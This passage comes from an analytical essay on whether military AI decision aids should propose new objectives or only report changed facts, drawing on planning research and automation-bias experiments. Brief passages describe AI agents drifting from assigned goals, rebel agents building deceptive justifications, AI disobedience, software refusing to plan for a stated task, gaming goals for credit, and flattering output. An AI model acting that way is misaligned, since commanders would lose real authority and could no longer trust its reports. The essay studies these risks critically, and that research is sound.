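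A goal similar to the original may still be worthless. If the column is due at hour 40, a brigade that leaves at hour 30 has taken 30 hours of casualties without helping it. The software can assess whether a weaker goal is close enough only if it has the purpose of the task as well as the task itself. Goal transformation also needs a trigger. Aha discusses it as a remedy for goals that an agent cannot achieve, but at hour 20 the brigade can still hold the crossing, so software that reconsidered goals only when planning failed would not reconsider this one.

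### When there are more goals than resources

Proposals to change an objective can also arise when resources are too short to achieve every goal. Smith's *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, written at NASA in 2004, addresses problems in which a planner has more goals than it can achieve and must pick some of them. Most planning software at the time took a fixed set of goals and reported failure if it could not achieve them all.

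Smith's example is a Mars rover with eight units of energy. Driving to rock 1 uses four units, sampling it uses three, and photographing it uses one. Rock 2 is also four units from the start, but only two from rock 1, and photographing it uses one. The rover can therefore sample and photograph rock 1 (4 + 3 + 1 = 8), or photograph both rocks (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8). But if the software calculates the energy for each goal separately from the starting point, the sample requires 7 units and each photograph requires 5, so the rover would seem able to achieve only one of the three goals. Smith's method therefore considers goals in combination, by treating them as cities where a traveling salesman with limited gas can collect prizes.

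Someone still has to set the prizes for optional goals. Geologists can say what a rock sample is worth compared with a photograph, though perhaps not easily. Smith later argued in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that planning has to be part of a process that begins before people have settled their goals. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) built a tool for that process in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, and it assigns no values to optional goals. The user picks some goals, sees a plan, and can ask why the plan leaves out another. In a delivery problem, a user who asks why a truck does not avoid a certain road learns that avoiding it would prevent one truck from carrying two particular packages.

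The tool's answers come from minimal unsolvable sets. A set of goals is unsolvable if no plan achieves all of them, and minimal if removing any one goal makes the rest achievable together. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) also uses minimal correction sets. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that must all be dropped, not just some of them, for the remaining goals to be achievable together.

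Suppose the brigade has four battalions, and its staff has listed these goals after hearing about the column:

| Goal | Battalions needed |
|---|---|
| Hold the crossing | 3 |
| Guard the northern road | 2 |
| Keep a reserve | 1 |
| Clear the enemy battery from the hills | 1 |

There are two minimal unsolvable sets. Holding the crossing and guarding the road would take five battalions, and so would holding the crossing, keeping a reserve and clearing the battery. The brigade can resolve both conflicts by giving up the crossing, by giving up the road and the reserve, or by giving up the road and the battery. A tool that explains conflicts would only show the commander these three choices.

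Software that chooses among the goals needs a value for each one. If the crossing is worth 5 points, the road 3, and the other two goals 1 each, leaving the crossing keeps goals worth 5 points and staying keeps goals worth 6, so the software recommends staying. If someone raises the road's value from 3 to 5, leaving keeps goals worth 7 points and the software recommends leaving. The list of conflicts stays the same. It depends on other entries, such as the claim that the crossing needs three battalions, which an officer can check more easily than the claim that the road is worth 5 points.

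However, explaining conflicts would not have revealed the problem at hour 20, because a goal can be pointless without conflicting with anything. Before anyone listed the northern road, the brigade had enough battalions, with four, to hold the crossing and keep a reserve.

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people. Online participants planned a family's afternoon, truck deliveries and a Mars rover's work, with 100 people on each problem. Half could ask why a plan left out a goal. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for high totals. Average scores were higher with explanations on all three problems. The difference was statistically significant throughout for the family's afternoon and from 15 minutes onward for the deliveries, but not for the rover.

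The experimenters excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question. This may have left that group with more diligent participants than the other group, so the true benefit could be smaller than measured. They also point out that existing algorithms could have found the highest-scoring plan, since the values were fixed. The study shows that explanations can help people understand a trade-off, but it did not compare explanations with a recommendation.

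### Proposals from language models

Fouilhé and colleagues added a language model so that users could ask about conflicts in ordinary English. They gave 131 people 15 minutes on a problem with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Out of a possible 27 points, participants with the language model averaged 20.8 and those who chose questions from a fixed list averaged 20.5. The difference was not significant.

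Their system answers "can" and "how" questions differently. If a user asks whether a plan can include another goal, it answers no when that would mean giving up something the plan already achieves. The researchers based this on human planners, whose sample answers never considered giving up an achieved goal. If the user asks how to achieve the goal, the system lists what to give up. A brigade commander who asked "Can we also guard the northern road?" would be told no, but one who asked "How could we guard the northern road?" would be given the option of leaving the crossing.

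Participants with the language model asked "can" questions far more than any other kind. The researchers think this may be because the software often suggested a "can" question about adding goals while keeping the current ones. Participants took 62 percent of their questions from the software's suggestions. Suggested questions could similarly steer users away from questioning an objective, even if the software recommends nothing.

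*RADAR-X* (2020), a planning interface that predates these models, can respond to a user's incompatible requests by showing the conflicts one at a time for the user to resolve, or by offering ready-made combinations that work. The second option is quicker, but the user sees less of what ruled out the other combinations.

Language models can also revise goals themselves. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agents built on these models, describes the revision as an update rule in which the new goal depends on the current goal, the tools available, and everything the agent has taken in and produced so far. The survey's example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and proposes new goals based on what it discovers. According to the survey, agents may alter their high-level goals "when permitted", but the update rule contains no term for permission,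 so a headquarters would have to enforce that condition outside the model.

*NavHarness* (2026) describes a more restrained arrangement, in which an agent follows spoken-style directions through buildings by setting itself one local goal at a time, such as walking to a yellow chair and turning left. If it meets an unexpected stairway, it sets itself the corrective goal of returning to the corridor. The original instruction limits what the corrective goal can be, and the agent carries unfinished stages forward without marking them complete. A command system could likewise keep the division's task on the screen, marked as unfinished, after the brigade turns to something else.

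### The case for proposals

Commanders expect this kind of advice from their staffs, and Aha imagined software in a similar role. It would monitor a mission, follow the staff's discussion of alternatives, form its own recommendations and recognize when to share them.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that good staff officers "own" a problem in a way software does not, because their advice affects their commander's decisions and their soldiers' lives. A person has to brief the plan and own the consequences. This is a good reason to have an officer adopt a proposal before it reaches the commander, but not to prevent the software from making one. An operations officer who had checked the proposal with the division could present it as their own advice, and the commander would have someone to question. The check would take minutes, which a brigade with 28 hours left can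 usually spare.

Supporters can also point to the casualties that result when a system doesn't propose a change. If holding the crossing causes three casualties an hour, holding it for another 28 hours when nobody needs the bridge would cause 84. A designer who rules out proposals bears some responsibility for those casualties if a proposal would have prevented them.

But an environmental-change display also alerts the commander. The argument therefore supports proposals only for cases in which a commander sees the change but doesn't conclude that the objective should change. Plan continuation errors suggest that such cases occur. They must be weighed against cases in which a proposal persuades a commander to leave a crossing that the division still needs, because people are harmed in those cases too.

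The third argument is that people can examine and refuse an explicit proposal, but may never notice implicit steering. A commander can say no to a proposal to move north, but when the 90 percent cutoff hid the plans with light losses, the commander had no proposal to refuse.

Language-model agents can also change objectives without proposing the change. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, compared the goals agents stated at the end of long simulations with the goals in their instructions. In one setting, the agents pursued an instrumental goal for part of the run, and the longer they did so, the more their stated goals departed from the assigned one. Those that drifted mostly described a hybrid of the two goals. The agents' statements generally matched their behavior, so a headquarters might catch some drift by regularly asking its software to state the current objective.

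An agent can also fail to change its objective when it should. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents would switch from maximizing profit to an environmental goal. Models in the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched immediately. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering also switched well, and the paper suggests that reasoning may protect against drift. These results are encouraging for a headquarters that must change its objective after its software has spent 20 hours planning to hold a bridge.

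The same software could still steer implicitly after making an explicit proposal. It could propose moving north, be refused, and keep ranking plans by how easily the brigade could move north later. The argument holds only if the software ranks plans by the stated objective until someone entitled to change it does so.

### The case against proposals

Critics first object that software may have the stated objective but not the political or operational reasons behind it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a July 2025 exercise at the U.S. Army War College in which students developed American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor their AI system, Donovan, brought it up. The lead facilitator noticed the omission.

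Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to considerations outside its data. The exercise is weak evidence for that, since the students missed Taiwan too and Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A newer model might well raise Taiwan. But even a much better model cannot take account of a reason its users have withheld. Suppose the division wants the enemy to believe that the column will still use the brigade's crossing, so that enemy reserves stay there. Only a few officers may know this. Judging by the data in the brigade's software, the task has lost its purpose, so a recommendation to leave would be reasonable, but following it would be disastrous.

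The brigade commander might not know about the deception either, so keeping the decision with a person at the brigade would not solve the problem, but sending the question to the division would. The objection therefore counts heavily against proposals to drop or replace an objective, but hardly at all against a proposal to ask the division about it.

The second worry is that software will favor goals it can measure or achieve. Aha describes software that flies uncrewed wingmen in simulated air combat and represents each goal as a set of desired scores, such as a score for its own safety. It can change its goal when it predicts failure or detects a better opportunity. It won 165 of 200 battles and lost five against a team run by software that former fighter pilots helped design. This is good evidence that changing goals can help when everyone agrees on what counts as winning, which in these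 trials meant destroying the other team.

A brigade has no such agreed score. If its software earns credit for completed goals, the software can improve its record by proposing easier ones. Human staffs may be tempted to do the same, and a commander can guard against either by judging each proposal against the original objective. A proposal to hold for 30 hours should state that a column arriving at hour 40 would find the crossing undefended. This check covers only losses the software can describe, so an officer still has to think of others, such as an ally's loss of confidence when the brigade leaves.

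A ready proposal can also anchor its readers, much as a starting number anchors people who adjust it. In another War College game that month, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

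Yet in the cyberattack exercise, the students ended with a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it is mixed. Experiments on how people respond to recommendations better show how strong the effect is. A headquarters can reduce the risk by showing the commander the changed facts first and, following Talbert's safeguard, having the commander record a view before opening the proposal.

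The last premise is that repeated proposals wear down resistance. Even if the commander never tires, repetition makes a mistaken acceptance more likely. Suppose the software makes the same mistaken proposal every hour for the remaining 28 hours, and the commander has a 5 percent chance of accepting it each time. The chance of accepting it at some point is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76 percent. The commander has to refuse again every hour, and may be unable to reverse a single acceptance once the enemy has taken the bank.

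Designers can deal with much of this by making a refusal last. The software would keep the proposal closed until a relevant fact changed, and then show what was new. Designers would have to choose the relevant facts carefully, because a loose standard would let the proposal return with every position report. In Aha's air combat trials, software with a full set of discrepancy checks changed its goals about five times as often as a version that checked only for incoming missiles.

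### Objecting without proposing a replacement

Some researchers want AI agents to be able to object to a goal. Aha and Coman argued in 2017 that protest, objection and rejection by AI agents can serve ethics and safety, as they do among people. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha gives several possible grounds for objecting, including that the agent has information the operator lacks, indicating that an objective will fail. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) similarly argues for AI teammates that can depart from instructions when following them would be counterproductive or unsafe, and proposes initial boundaries for this.

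Decision-support software can object to an objective without proposing a new one. At the crossing, an objection might read: "The recorded purpose of this task has lapsed. The division should review it." This goes further than reporting that "assumption 3 has failed", because it includes a judgment that someone should reconsider the objective. But it does not suggest where the brigade should go instead.

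Objecting to a task requires less knowledge than proposing a replacement. The software needs grounds for doubting the present task, and can be right about that without knowing what the division wants next. An objection also gives the commander no ready answer to anchor on, and the software gains nothing by favoring goals that are easy to measure. But an objection may still push the commander away from a task that the division has secret reasons to keep, and it can become as wearing as a proposal if the software repeats it. It is also less helpful to a commander with very little time.

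Software that only advises could go beyond proposing a new objective and reject the current one by refusing to plan for it. If it refused to plan for holding a bridge, a commander who depended on it would have formal authority to stay but no workable plan for staying. If the brigade is part of a deception, it needs good plans for the crossing even more. The software should therefore record its objection and keep planning for the stated objective as well as it can.

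How the software argues for a change also affects the commander's authority. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses "counternarrative intelligence", an agent's ability to produce alternative narratives that justify its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively." A commander who changed an objective because of a deceptive narrative would not have seen what the decision depended on, and so would lack effective authority over it. An objection that gives the recorded purpose, the report that contradicts it and the time of that report is less eloquent, but a staff officer can check it with one call to the division.

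## How people respond to information and to recommendations

Experiments can show whether a commander would check such an objection, ignore it or act on it at once. Psychologists have compared reports with recommendations for decades, mostly in cockpits and simulated air defense. They distinguish status displays, which describe the situation, from command displays, which show the operator what to do. In the crossing example, "assumption 3 no longer holds" resembles a status display, and "recommend giving up the crossing" resembles a command display.

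### Pilots in icing conditions

The clearest comparison is in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001). Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift on the iced surface. Pilots need to know where the ice is, because the recovery from a tail stall is nearly the opposite of the recovery from a wing stall, but they may be unable to see the tail.

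Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator. Eight of the approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail, and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose team was developing the icing system, report that pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. In one of the team's charts, pilots stalled 30 percent of the time with no aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. The chart does not separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports. Errors also did more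 harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

If those rates hold across all the approaches, the aid caused more stalls than it prevented. Pilots using it would have stalled 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without it. The aid would have had to be right about 83 percent of the time just to match the stall rate without it. The required accuracy may be higher, since pilots would probably trust a more accurate aid more and catch fewer of its mistakes.

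Wrong commands probably do more damage than wrong diagnoses because they remove a step at which people catch errors. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with tail ice. If the pilot receives only the response, they have to infer the diagnosis before they can question it.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who put more weight on time, would use a command display for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. They would use a status display when a wrong action would have severe consequences or the crew has longer to decide. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, too few to show how large the difference between the displays is.

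### Other tests of the same comparison

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had earlier compared the two kinds of aid in an aircraft identification task and also found that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a similar test in a simulated command-and-control task, in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Their software was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. With the more reliable software, wrong recommendations hurt accuracy more than wrong information did.

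That result makes sense because people check an aid less when it is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate aid can be the better one even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose software is right 80 percent of the time and its users catch half of its errors, which leaves 10 uncaught errors in every 100 recommendations. An improved version is right 95 percent of the time, but its users catch only one error in ten, which leaves 4.5. The improved version is worse only if its remaining errors are much more serious, as they could be if they occur in situations that nobody anticipated.

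Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to see how performance changes as automation takes over more of a task. Automation can gather information, analyze it, select an action or carry the action out, and the degree of automation rises with each stage. As Johnson (2025) summarizes the results, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about the situation and recovered less well when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues found that these problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. One of the two messages at hour 20 gives an analysis, and the other recommends an action.

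Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex work. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that nobody can deduce from experiments of this sort how people will perform in a complex one. A brigade headquarters is more complex than a landing approach. Dozens of people look at the same information, so someone is more likely to notice a wrong recommendation, but each person may also assume that somebody else has checked it.

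### When the recommendation comes early

Unlike someone identifying a target or recovering from a stall, a planner has to think of the options before choosing one. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied 30 airline pilots who had to revise a route during a flight. In some versions of the planning software, the pilots sketched routes or set conditions for the computer to meet. In another, the computer also suggested its own route as soon as the problem arose.

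An early computer-generated plan tended to narrow the pilots' search, and some accepted it even though it was weaker than one they could have found. Layton and colleagues attribute this danger to brittleness, the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate because its model of the world is incomplete. The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights, and reported it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*.

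This experimental evidence matches the concern about anchoring in the War College games. When people see a plan before they have thought about the problem, they have no ideas of their own to compare it with. For example, if the brigade's software proposes moving north in its first message, the staff may compare three ways of moving north and never consider keeping one battalion at the bridge.

### Cadets and an aircraft identification test

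Most of this earlier work involved civilians and software far simpler than today's. In 2026, researchers published two large experiments with military personnel.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

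Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing tests. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The public group barely responded to either description.

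Cadets and the public showed almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust by a wide margin. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved the AI, so about 524 easier trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. It therefore appears to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes limiting the analysis to trials in which the two conflicted. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would count as averse. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, so this would have happened often. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in their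 own judgment, not because they distrusted the AI.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is stronger evidence, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were better at the practice task. Yet neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for both. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI errors familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology.

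Answering before seeing the advice may also have helped both groups, because following wrong advice then meant withdrawing a judgment they had just made. The pilots who received early route suggestions had no such judgment to defend. This somewhat supports Talbert's safeguard of having analysts record their own view first, but the experiment did not measure the effect because no group saw the advice first.

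### Soldiers judging AI-recommended strikes

The other study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the AI or human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that people might defer to a machine because it seems objective, or prefer a human analyst because it is unclear who would answer for a machine's mistake.

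In a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when they expected high collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

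The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. However, it only compares trust in one source with trust in another, and people can trust both too much. Suppose that half the proposed targets from each source are valid, and officers approve 80 percent of those from analysts and 70 percent of those from the AI. The officers would appear averse to the AI, yet they would be approving many invalid targets from both sources. To show that officers rely on the AI less than its accuracy warrants, a study would have to check their approvals against whether each target was valid.

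The result was different for participants who received more detailed information through explainable-AI features, which show users some of the basis for an output. They were about as willing to approve strikes recommended by the AI as those recommended by analysts. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the added detail as three pieces of source data for each scenario. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, the features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

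A smaller gap reflects better decisions if the extra detail led people to approve sound recommendations that they would otherwise have refused. But the detail could also have raised approvals by making every recommendation look better researched, without improving anyone's judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, particularly among people who know little about AI. They say the best remedies get users to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. At the crossing, the time of the column's last position report would help an officer verify a proposal, but a statement that the software considered 14 factors would not.

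### A preference for information

People also seem to want the facts behind advice. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes experiments by Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio in which hundreds of students considered fictional decisions, such as which job to apply for. The students rated several kinds of advice from a friend: which option to take, which to avoid, how to go about deciding, information about the options, and sympathy. They liked every kind but consistently preferred information.

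In a second study, the students imagined asking an expert where to locate a store, how to lay off staff and how to invest an inheritance. They again valued information most, but they also welcomed a specific recommendation, especially about the investment. Dalal and Bonaccio advised people to provide information with any recommendation they make. They measured the students' satisfaction but not the quality of their decisions, so the results cannot show which kind of advice leads to better choices. The results suggest, however, that a commander who asks the software what to do next may welcome an answer that would seem presumptuous if unprompted.

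### Soldiers who ignored the aid

In Australia, a decision aid made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. The clips showed an unknown person who might be carrying a rifle, a camera, a handgun or a phone, and the participant had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after the participant had positively identified hostile intent.

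Some clips had object labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels didn't recommend a decision, so the clips tested a status display. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions. The object the person was carrying mattered much more. In the first set of clips, participants decided correctly less often when the person was carrying a camera than when the person was carrying a rifle.

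Dobos and colleagues told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The researchers also suggest that people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In the lower-resolution version of the first scene, people without labels did somewhat worse, although chance could explain the difference. Labels could plausibly help more when the picture is poor, because viewers then have less to go on.

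The experiment does not suggest that such displays will either improve or corrupt decisions. It does raise a problem for environmental-change displays. A commander who trusts a map and the view from the riverbank may give the message "assumption 3 no longer holds" as little attention as these trainees gave the labels.

### Why the results differ

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found nearly the opposite. Their participants put too much trust in a humanlike robot's advice when trying to tell enemy combatants from civilians in uncertain conditions. They trusted the robot as much on a screen as in person.

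Much of the disagreement among these experiments probably comes from what people could check for themselves and what following the aid involved.

| Experiment | What people could check | What following the aid involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder | How the aircraft handled, but not always the ice itself | Starting a recovery at once |
| Kahn and colleagues | The picture against a guide | Withdrawing an answer they had just given |
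| *Black Box Warfare* | The intelligence shown, with more detail in one version | Approving a strike |
| Dobos and colleagues | Video of the person and what they were carrying | Taking a label's word for what was on the screen |

People who could see the answer relied on an aid less. The Australian trainees could usually see whether a person was holding a weapon, but the pilots, who could feel that something was wrong with the aircraft, might not know which surface had iced up. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made their images uncertain. A brigade commander cannot see the column either, and so may rely heavily on what the software reports about it.

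High stakes can affect people's reliance on a system in different ways. High expected harm to civilians made the Israeli participants more reluctant to accept the AI's information, while the pilots, who had a great deal to lose in a real stall, often followed wrong advice. This may be because refusing a strike leaves things as they are, whereas a pilot who does nothing about ice may crash. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. They trusted it more for nonlethal purposes, with some human control and with international oversight. These senior officers are closer than cadets to the people who set objectives, but Lushenko measured their attitudes, and they might behave differently during a crisis.

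Training may explain part of the gap between cadets and the public. Time pressure explains part of the gap between the laboratory and the field. A pilot near a stall has seconds to act, while someone answering a survey about a strike can take as long as they like, and no one dies as a result of their answer. Survey participants also have no queue of other targets to approve and no superior pressing them to clear it faster.

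That is one reason the Israeli results do not establish what happened with Lavender in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that use of the system reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They also point out that procedures can require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure would make the same errors as one with automation bias, but training the operator would not help, because the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure.

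### From actions to objectives

None of these experiments tested how people respond when an aid proposes a different objective. The pilots were trying to land safely throughout, the cadets were identifying aircraft, and the Israeli participants were judging strikes. Participants in the experiment by Clare and colleagues did receive new objectives, but from a simulated command center that had already decided on them. The DASH trials compared plans for problems that the organizers had set.

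The flight-planning research comes closest. In *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, Smith, Layton and McCoy designed their test software for choosing alternate routes or destinations when weather, traffic or a malfunction disrupted a flight. Diverting to another airport gives up the original destination, much as moving north gives up the crossing. But airlines and pilots agree in advance that safety comes before arriving at a particular airport, so a diversion follows priorities already set. The brigade commander has no such agreed ranking between the crossing and the northern road.

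Even so, the finding about wrong recommendations probably transfers, because it depends on a missing step in the reasoning rather than on anything specific to aircraft. A proposal to change an objective leaves out more steps than a command to add engine power, and an error in any of them could make the proposal wrong. The criteria suggested by Bragg and colleagues also favor reporting at hour 20, because abandoning a crossing the division still needs would have severe consequences and the brigade has 28 hours left. Even a commander with two hours to respond has far more time than a pilot near a stall.

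It is much less clear whether commanders would be averse to a proposed objective. The Israeli participants' doubts about AI led to fewer strikes. A commander with the same doubts about a proposal to leave the crossing would stay and keep losing soldiers at a bridge that may not be needed. A commander might also accept this proposal more readily than a strike, because it would take the brigade out of danger. The experiments can't be used to predict which reaction would be stronger.

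Aversion would not necessarily keep the number of changes small, either. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved only one in ten of the system's targets, they would still approve 1,825 a year. Likewise, a commander who rejects most proposed objectives could still change objectives more often than one who receives no proposals.

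Trust is also harder to adjust when proposals are rare. The pilots had 20 approaches in which to learn how far to rely on the aid, but a commander might see ten proposals to change an objective in a year. Software that is right 70 percent of the time would get at least nine of those ten right about 15 percent of the time, and the commander would then think it much better than it was. The cadets could go by how thoroughly the experimenters said an adviser had been tested, but software that proposes changes to objectives is currently untested for this purpose.

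These calculations depend on knowing afterward which proposals were right. That is possible when the question is whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but two competent commanders with the same facts could disagree about whether to leave the crossing. Automation bias is hard to identify when people cannot agree on what an accurate output would be.

Experimenters could avoid this problem by measuring how much the recommendation changes people's decisions. They could give every participant the same facts about the column, and have the software recommend staying to one group, leaving to another and nothing to a third. If 70 percent of the second group left and only 30 percent of the first, the recommendation would account for the 40-point difference, regardless of which choice was better. The experimenters could also let participants call the division before deciding, and record who did,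 to distinguish commanders who followed the software after a call from those who followed it without asking.

A fourth group should receive no alert, to test for errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Kahn and colleagues tested errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and their design could not detect errors of omission. These may be the greater danger when an objective has lapsed. Officers who have learned to expect a warning when an assumption fails may take the absence of one as confirmation that the crossing still matters, and stop asking where the column is.

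## Choosing between the designs

A display can leave a commander holding a crossing that nobody needs, and a proposal can lead a commander to give up one that the division still needs. Which design is better depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### A calculation with invented numbers

None of the experiments measured those rates for objectives, so every number in this calculation is invented. Suppose headquarters review their objectives 1,000 times, and the objective is obsolete in 10 percent of the reviews. Commanders miss this 40 percent of the time with highlights alone and 15 percent with proposals. When the objective is sound, the software wrongly proposes a change 10 percent of the time, and commanders accept half of those proposals.

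In the 100 reviews with an obsolete objective, commanders miss 40 with highlights alone and 15 with proposals, so proposals prevent 25 misses. In the other 900 reviews, the software makes 90 wrong proposals and commanders accept 45 of them, so proposals cause 45 wrong changes. Proposals therefore do less harm than highlights alone only if a miss is more than 1.8 times (45 ÷ 25) as harmful as a wrong change.

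The general formula is:

break-even ratio = (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *r*)

Here *p* is the chance that the objective is obsolete, *f* the chance that the software proposes changing a sound one, *a* the chance that the commander accepts such a proposal, and *r* the fall in the miss rate (0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25). The table changes the assumptions and keeps everything else the same.

| Assumption changed | Wrong changes per 1,000 reviews | Misses prevented | Break-even ratio |
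|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Software wrongly proposes a change 2% of the time | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| Commanders accept 80% of wrong proposals | 72 | 25 | 2.88 |
| Commanders accept 20% of wrong proposals, but miss 30% of obsolete objectives | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Only 2% of objectives are obsolete | 49 | 5 | 9.8 |
| Better highlights cut misses without proposals to 25% | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |

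More accurate software strengthens the case for proposals the most. The main factor against them is the rarity of obsolete objectives, because when few objectives are obsolete, a larger share of proposals are false alarms, as most alerts on a busy display are. Better highlights also weaken the case, since they leave fewer misses for proposals to prevent.

General skepticism does not help here. In the row where commanders accept only 20 percent of wrong proposals, they also reject more good ones, and the ratio stays at 1.8. To help, training would have to make commanders better at telling good proposals from wrong ones.

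Whether a real case exceeds the break-even ratio depends on how many casualties each kind of error would cause. Holding a useless bridge for 28 hours at three casualties an hour leads to 84 casualties. If leaving a bridge that the column still needs would lead to 200, mostly in the garrison, a miss causes only 0.42 times as many casualties as a wrong change, and the display is better. If the brigade could return to the bank with ten casualties, the ratio is 8.4 and proposals are clearly better. But a commander who misses the change at hour 20 might still notice it at hour 26, when a new shift asks where the column is. The miss would then cause 18 casualties, and the ratio would be 1.8, at which the two designs are equally good.

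### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that commanders with only a display never drop a sound objective, but some will. If they dropped one in nine of the 900 reviews, proposals would add only 36 wrong changes and the break-even ratio would fall to 1.44.

It also treats errors as random. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the research institute IAPS, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe ways they might not be. An enemy could feed the software false sensor data, and would have most reason to trigger a proposal to leave the crossing when leaving would do the most damage. The software might also produce output that its users want to see. It would then not flag problems with the objectives a commander is most attached to, which are probably the ones the commander is most likely to misjudge without help.

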